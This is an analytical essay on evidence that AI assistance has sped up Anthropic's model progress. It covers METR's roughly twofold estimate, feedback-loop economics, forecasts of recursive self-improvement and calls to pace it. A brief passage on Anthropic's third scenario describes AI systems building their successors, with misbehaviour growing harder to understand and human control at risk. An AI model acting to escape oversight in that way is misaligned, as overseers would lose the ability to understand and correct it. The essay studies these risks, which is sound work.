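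| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score, but not the choice of models. METR also had to assume how difficulty is distributed across tasks. Different assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

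This assumption matters because the newest models solve nearly all the easier tasks. How much they have improved then depends on how much harder the remaining tasks are, and the scores alone can't show that. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a similar point about intelligence tests. Rises in IQ from 85 to 100 and from 115 to 130 are both 15 points, but they needn't be the same increase in intelligence.

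A figure of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. Most of the range is well above that, so Anthropic's progress on these tests probably did speed up, but the evidence for any exact figure is weak. Not everyone on METR's team agreed with its overall judgement of "about twice", which also draws on evidence it couldn't publish.

The figure of 1.4 is the hardest to reconcile with the main estimate. METR offers two explanations for why including other developers' models lowers the result so much. One is that Anthropic's models in 2024 and early 2025 were better than their scores implied. Some of the later rise would then not be real, and the true acceleration may be closer to 1.4. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The competitors' scores would then exaggerate what their models can do, and 1.9 would be the better guide to Anthropic's progress.

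Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025. A company that has fallen behind can improve quickly for a while by adopting methods that already work elsewhere. If Anthropic did this, some of the acceleration would be catching up, and its progress might slow again afterwards.

Another explanation is that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos Preview, which came out in April 2026 and was far better than the models before it. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped at Mythos and otherwise continued at the old rate. A company might get such a jump from one unusually large model without being able to repeat it.

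The unreleased models continued to improve faster than the old trend, which makes it less likely that a one-time jump at Mythos explains the acceleration by itself. Mowshowitz says that including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in one of Anthropic's system cards, to about 1.9. The data also fit a jump combined with a faster trend. When dprkay allowed for a jump at Mythos, the slope afterwards was still 1.63 times the earlier one, and it was 1.69 times when dprkay assumed that Mythos took ten weeks to affect the research. These are rough fits to a handful of points, but they suggest that the acceleration doesn't depend entirely on one model.

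### Tests and real work

Every figure so far concerns tasks that people can specify clearly and grade. METR limits its conclusion to such tasks, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far the findings apply to more complex work. This is a serious limit because models have been much worse at judging which experiments are worth running than at writing the code for them. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast on the AECI but considerably more slowly as researchers.

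Tuning could also widen the gap between test scores and real ability. Most of the AECI's benchmarks are Anthropic's own, and a company naturally works on the abilities it measures. People also write new benchmarks when the old ones become too easy for models. *General capability* warns that two measures that speed up at the same time may share a flaw rather than confirm each other. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving rapidly on METR's tests, but because of this risk, their finding is only partly independent support for the AECI result. They also found that abilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

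Loss offers a check that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of benchmarks. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining loss curve. Pretraining is the first stage of training, and loss measures how badly the model predicts text:

loss = average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. The loss for that word is 0.69 if p is 50 per cent and 0.11 if p is 90 per cent. A lower loss is better, and averaging over a large amount of text makes the measure very precise.

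But pretraining loss can't show how fast Anthropic's research is progressing. More compute and better algorithms both lower it, so a faster fall might mean only that the company had bought more chips. Equal falls in loss also don't necessarily mean equal gains in ability. And a steady loss curve would be compatible with METR's result, because pretraining loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes later.

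### How much of the acceleration came from AI

Even if Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast, AI may not be the cause. Epoch AI found that progress on its index sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024, when AI was doing very little research. That change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with companies' growing use of reinforcement learning. Evidently, people can nearly double the rate of progress by finding a good new method. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so the acceleration METR found is in addition to the one in April 2024.

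METR first considered compute. Training with more compute makes models better, but Anthropic was already increasing its training compute quickly before October 2025, so that growth would have had to speed up to make the trend steeper. METR had Anthropic's figures for the compute used in each kind of training, including pretraining and reinforcement learning, and was confident that faster compute growth did not explain the acceleration.

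The remaining explanations are AI, hiring, and new ideas that people had without much help from AI. The staff METR interviewed disagreed about which mattered most. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to dprkay, a third researcher's favoured explanation appears in METR's report only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

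METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. It called this estimate substantially uncertain and thought factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) points out that METR cited no decisive evidence for the cause. The 80 per cent figure is best read as the informed opinion of people who had seen more than they could publish.

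Suppose the models are improving twice as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase. Without the extra help from AI, they would be improving 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI multiplies the rate of progress by about 1.67. That would take a labour acceleration of about 3.5, by Greenblatt's conversion from labour to progress.

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure for their own work. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, they said that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. If that were a true labour acceleration, the models would be improving about three times as fast by Greenblatt's conversion, which is at the top of the range METR considered plausible. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the polls have the same weaknesses as Anthropic's March poll.

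### Compute for experiments

METR's finding about training compute doesn't cover the compute used to run experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that growth in experimental compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50 per cent.

Tadepalli points out that if Claude lets researchers prepare twice as many experiments, Anthropic has a strong reason to buy enough chips to run them. Some of the extra progress then comes from the chips. As an example, Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experimental compute.

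If labour and experimental compute both double, progress on algorithms doubles. Doubling labour alone would multiply it by about 1.46, and doubling compute alone by about 1.37, so labour contributes 55 per cent of the increase on a logarithmic scale. If that split applied to the 80 per cent of the acceleration that METR credits to AI, AI's labour would account for only 44 per cent of the whole acceleration.

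Whether to subtract the progress due to those chips from AI's share depends on the question. If Anthropic bought them because Claude had produced more experiments worth running, AI was still the reason for the extra progress. But Anthropic might have bought many of them anyway. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the company's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and points out that more revenue means more money for compute. Tadepalli's lower share is more useful for judging what Claude's labour could achieve by itself.

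### Anthropic's estimate in August

Anthropic published its own conclusion in its August 2026 risk report, three months before METR's. The company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models.

METR also read a private version of the report, which was more equivocal. Brinsa says Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

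METR was right about this. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions in the version of the policy that took effect in July. Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI R&D. It must also be plausible that the speedup came from AI automating the work rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

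Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

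The August figure and METR's estimate measure slightly different things. Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what it would have been without AI, whereas METR compared the models' progress with an earlier period in which AI already helped a little. By METR's estimates, AI multiplied progress by about 1.67 in October, which is also less than 2. So the two organisations disagreed more about how to describe a number close to the threshold than about how much AI contributed.

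### The rate in February 2026

METR's faster period began in October 2025, so it includes February 2026, when Krieger gave his talk. But a straight line fitted to a whole year gives a single rate for that year. If progress was speeding up throughout, the rate would have been below 1.9 in February and above it in October 2026. After trying several trendlines, dprkay suspected that the acceleration was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently.

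Better tools also take time to affect the models. Researchers have to learn to use them, run experiments with them, and then train a model that uses what they found. Any help that Claude Opus 4.6 gave researchers in February would mostly have improved models finished months later. The models Anthropic released that month had benefited more from the weaker tools of 2025.

Amodei's estimate from the same month, a speed-up of 15 to 20 per cent, also suggests a modest effect. If the models were improving 1.5 times as fast in February, and AI multiplied the rate by 1.15 to 1.2, AI would explain about 40 to 50 per cent of the acceleration, compared with METR's estimate of 80 per cent for October. Both inputs are guesses, but a smaller share in February fits METR's view that other factors mattered a lot in late 2025.

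## Whether the speed-up will feed on itself

If METR is right that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, the company has had one large speed-up, but that is not yet a feedback loop. If Claude doubled the pace of research once and never helped any more than that, the models would improve twice as fast for a while, and then progress would slow as researchers ran out of easy improvements. The speed-up feeds on itself only if each better model speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down.

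### When a loop sustains itself

Economists express this condition with a single number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date on improving software doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI work a company can get out of a fixed stock of chips. If it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally capable model.

Research in most fields has diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues point to computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where steady progress has taken more and more researchers. AI companies have so far coped by hiring people and buying chips. If AI did all the research, better software would supply the extra researchers, even if the company bought no more chips. Progress would then accelerate if r were above 1, continue at the same rate if r were 1, and slow down if r were below 1.

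To see why, take an r of 1.2 and call all the research done so far 100 units.

1. To double software efficiency, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78. The AI researchers must therefore do 78 more units.
2. The next doubling takes the total from 178 units to about 317, which is another 139.
3. The chips now run twice as many AI researchers, so those 139 units take only as long as 70 would have taken before.
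4. Seventy is about 11 per cent less than 78, so the second doubling takes about 11 per cent less time than the first.

With an r of 0.7, the first doubling takes 169 units and the second takes 455. Even with twice as many researchers, the second doubling takes about 35 per cent longer. The general rule is:

time for the next doubling / time for the last one = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes six months, the later ones go like this:

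| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 8.1 months | 6 months | 5.3 months |
| Fifth | 20 months | 6 months | 3.8 months |
| Tenth | 87 months | 6 months | 2.1 months |
| All ten together | 27 years | 5 years | 3.1 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. With a value of 1.2, those ten doublings take a little over three years instead of five, so exceeding the threshold slightly wouldn't cause an overnight explosion. The calculation also assumes that the extra AI researchers have enough compute for their experiments, which nobody has established.

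### While people still do part of the research

The threshold of 1 applies only if AI does all the research, which it did not do in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues use a more general test. For each link in a feedback loop, they take the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent, and they multiply these numbers along the loop.

Suppose r is 1.4, but people still do so much of the work that doubling software efficiency raises total research effort by only about 41 per cent, which is half a doubling. Multiplying 1.4 by 0.5 gives 0.7, which is below the 1 needed for the loop to sustain itself. Each doubling would take about 16 per cent longer than the last, even though AI was helping. With the same r, the loop would become self-sustaining once a doubling of efficiency raised research effort by about 64 per cent.

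In their September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues made a back-of-the-envelope estimate of how strong the real loops were. They concluded that the loops were not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration but appeared to be getting stronger. This is compatible with METR's finding, because Anthropic's staff and its stock of chips were growing at the same time. The acceleration would be self-sustaining if AI could keep it going without that growth.

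Full automation would also bring a one-off jump in labour, whatever the value of r. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task of up to eight hours. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, though they say the figure could be ten times too high or too low. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than current models. This jump could speed up research enormously, but r determines whether the pace would keep rising afterwards.

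### Estimates of r

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded from the evidence then available that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI had automated AI research. But that evidence was limited. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates r for several kinds of software, including chess programs, and calls frequent data on software research "the exception rather than the rule".

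*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives the most useful estimates of r for AI, covering computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold of 1, but the 90 per cent intervals are very wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. In two of the three fields, r could easily be below 1.

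Chan and colleagues worked out what the average of the central estimates would mean after full automation. They assumed that the first doubling would take 4.5 months and found that each later doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

This is probably too fast, even if their average r of about 1.4 is right. For the same r, the simpler rule above gives 82 per cent, and about 23 months to reach the tenfold pace. The results differ because the simpler rule assumes that doubling the number of researchers working at once doubles the rate of progress, while the averaged estimates imply that it multiplies the rate by 2.6. That is hard to believe, because people working side by side often duplicate each other's efforts. According to Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the usual assumption is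 that doubling the researchers less than doubles the rate of progress.

The historical data also come from years when companies were using much more compute every year. Some of what looks like better software may have worked only because of the extra chips. The transformer, for example, improves efficiency much more in large training runs than in small ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a few such changes may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency, and that most software progress might come from better data. If so, r would be lower for a company limited to the chips it already owned, which is the case the condition describes.

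Other errors could make the estimates of r too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which can miss contributions from neighbouring fields. Most estimates cover only the efficiency of training, but the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on how efficiently the models run, and nobody knows whether the two kinds of efficiency have a similar r. Most estimates also leave out improvements in the later stages of training and in the tools around a model, which could make r higher. Gains in ability could also raise r, since many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant one.

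Based on the published numbers, r is therefore more likely than not to be above 1, but those numbers are too weak to support a prediction. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI models, which would allow much better estimates.

### How long one cycle takes

With an r of 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 55 months. Nobody expects this. Chan and colleagues say r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, adds a reason growth might fall short of the formula well before then.

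The formula treats improvement as continuous, but a real loop proceeds in steps. A company trains a model, researchers or AI agents use it to find improvements, and the company puts those improvements into the next model. Ord calls the time for one cycle the generation time. He proves that if the generation time can't fall below some minimum, efficiency can't become infinite in a finite time, however much each cycle adds. This is because a company can complete only a finite number of cycles before any given date, and each one brings a finite gain.

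Growth could still be faster than exponential, and Ord considers this the default outcome for a strong loop. People might find it nearly as hard to keep up with as infinite growth. But the result shows that cycle time matters as well as r.

At Chan and colleagues' tenfold pace, software efficiency would double about every two weeks, while a full training run can take three months or more. To keep up that pace, a company would have to make each new run roughly a hundred times as efficient as the last, or find most of its improvements without training a new model from scratch. Nobody knows how much improvement the second option allows.

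### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic set out three possible futures in its June essay.

In the first scenario, progress stalls, either because AI needs a new idea to acquire research taste or because the world can't make chips and supply electricity fast enough. Anthropic considers this unlikely because it has seen no slowdown so far, but growth that will eventually level off can look exponential until shortly before it does.

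In the second scenario, AI does most of the development work while people still set research directions and judge results. Anthropic thinks this scenario is the most likely one. It imagines a company of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or 100,000, though human review and other slow steps would limit the overall pace.

In the third scenario, AI systems design and build their own successors, and people mostly check the work. The pace of progress would depend on compute and on how quickly the systems found more efficient methods. Anthropic calls this scenario "plausible" and is least certain about whether people could keep control. The rare cases of bad behaviour in today's models might become more common and harder to understand as one model built the next.

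The second and third scenarios differ in who does the research, but that doesn't determine whether the loop sustains itself. AI could run every step of research and progress would still slow down if r were 0.7. The loop could also be strong enough to accelerate progress while people kept a small role in it.

### Forecasts of when AI will build its successor

Jack Clark's estimate of at least 60 per cent by the end of 2028 is for the third scenario. He told Axios that he was looking at a technological trend and that "if anything, the speed will accelerate further". Chan and colleagues, who include Clark, extend the trend in the length of tasks that models can complete, and tentatively expect AI to be able to do research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. But that trend comes mostly from tasks with clear criteria for success, so it is weak evidence of when AI will be able to choose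 research directions.

Mowshowitz expects a faster timetable. He reads METR's assessment as showing that a "naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement possibly less than a year away, with no clear bottlenecks. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's automation index and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong, that bottlenecks could appear, or that companies could choose to stop.

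METR reported seeing no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this, so outsiders can't tell how hard METR looked or what it would have counted as a bottleneck. Anthropic was also rapidly adding chips and staff at the time, which could have hidden strongly diminishing returns for the same reason that past data may exaggerate r. Mowshowitz has good grounds for thinking that automation could come soon, but much weaker grounds for thinking that the loop would then run away.

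### The sceptics and the commercial interests

The Batch, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called recursive self-improvement "distant" in *RSI Is the New AGI*. Its main reason was that getting from agents that carry out engineers' requests to agents that manage the whole effort would probably take several breakthroughs. It also quoted Matthew Barnett, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, on "data and compute bottlenecks".

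The gap was real in June 2026, and people at Anthropic still made the main decisions that autumn. But The Batch gave no argument that closing the gap would need breakthroughs rather than more of the same progress. Barnett's point about data is more specific, and Chan and colleagues agree that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Reinforcement learning should make up for some of the shortfall in AI research, but less in fields such as biology, where tests are slow and expensive.

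In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa said he expected AI to keep progressing and saw no cause for concern: "Maybe things will speed up; maybe it won't". That is a reasonable response to the share of code Claude writes, which is not evidence about r. But he was speaking in June, before METR found an acceleration in the models themselves. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, said the big AI companies were "jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train".

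Anthropic had something to gain. It had confidentially filed to go public a few days before the essay appeared, not long after investors valued it at close to $1 trillion. Its shares began trading on 19 November, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Axios called Clark's announcement "also a positioning play", because Anthropic's brand depends on being the responsible company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

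Other companies also benefit from the idea. The Information reported that a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence had raised $650 million, that Inherent, which is pursuing self-improving AI, had raised $50 million, and that Ricursive had raised $300 million for AI tools that design chips. OpenAI sponsored a conference on the subject. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft helped write Chan and colleagues' paper, as did academics including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Some sceptics have a stake too. DeepLearning.AI sells courses in AI, and The Batch opposes any pause in AI development.

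These interests are a good reason to discount a company's unsupported forecasts, including Clark's 60 per cent, but they don't explain why people with no models to sell are worried too. Mowshowitz is more alarmed than most people at Anthropic, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* argues that the company understated the risks. Cunningham and colleagues, most of them university economists, are a better guide to the state of the loop because they tried to measure its strength. In September they concluded that the loop wasn't yet self-sustaining.

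### Calls to slow the loop

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at global coordination. In November, he called for a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly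 more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait, with an exception for safety and security work, and delayed the start of its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks. In Ord's terms, a compulsory wait sets a minimum generation time. A 14-day wait would lengthen a three-month cycle by at most about 15 per cent, but the percentage would be far higher if AI cut the cycle to a few weeks.
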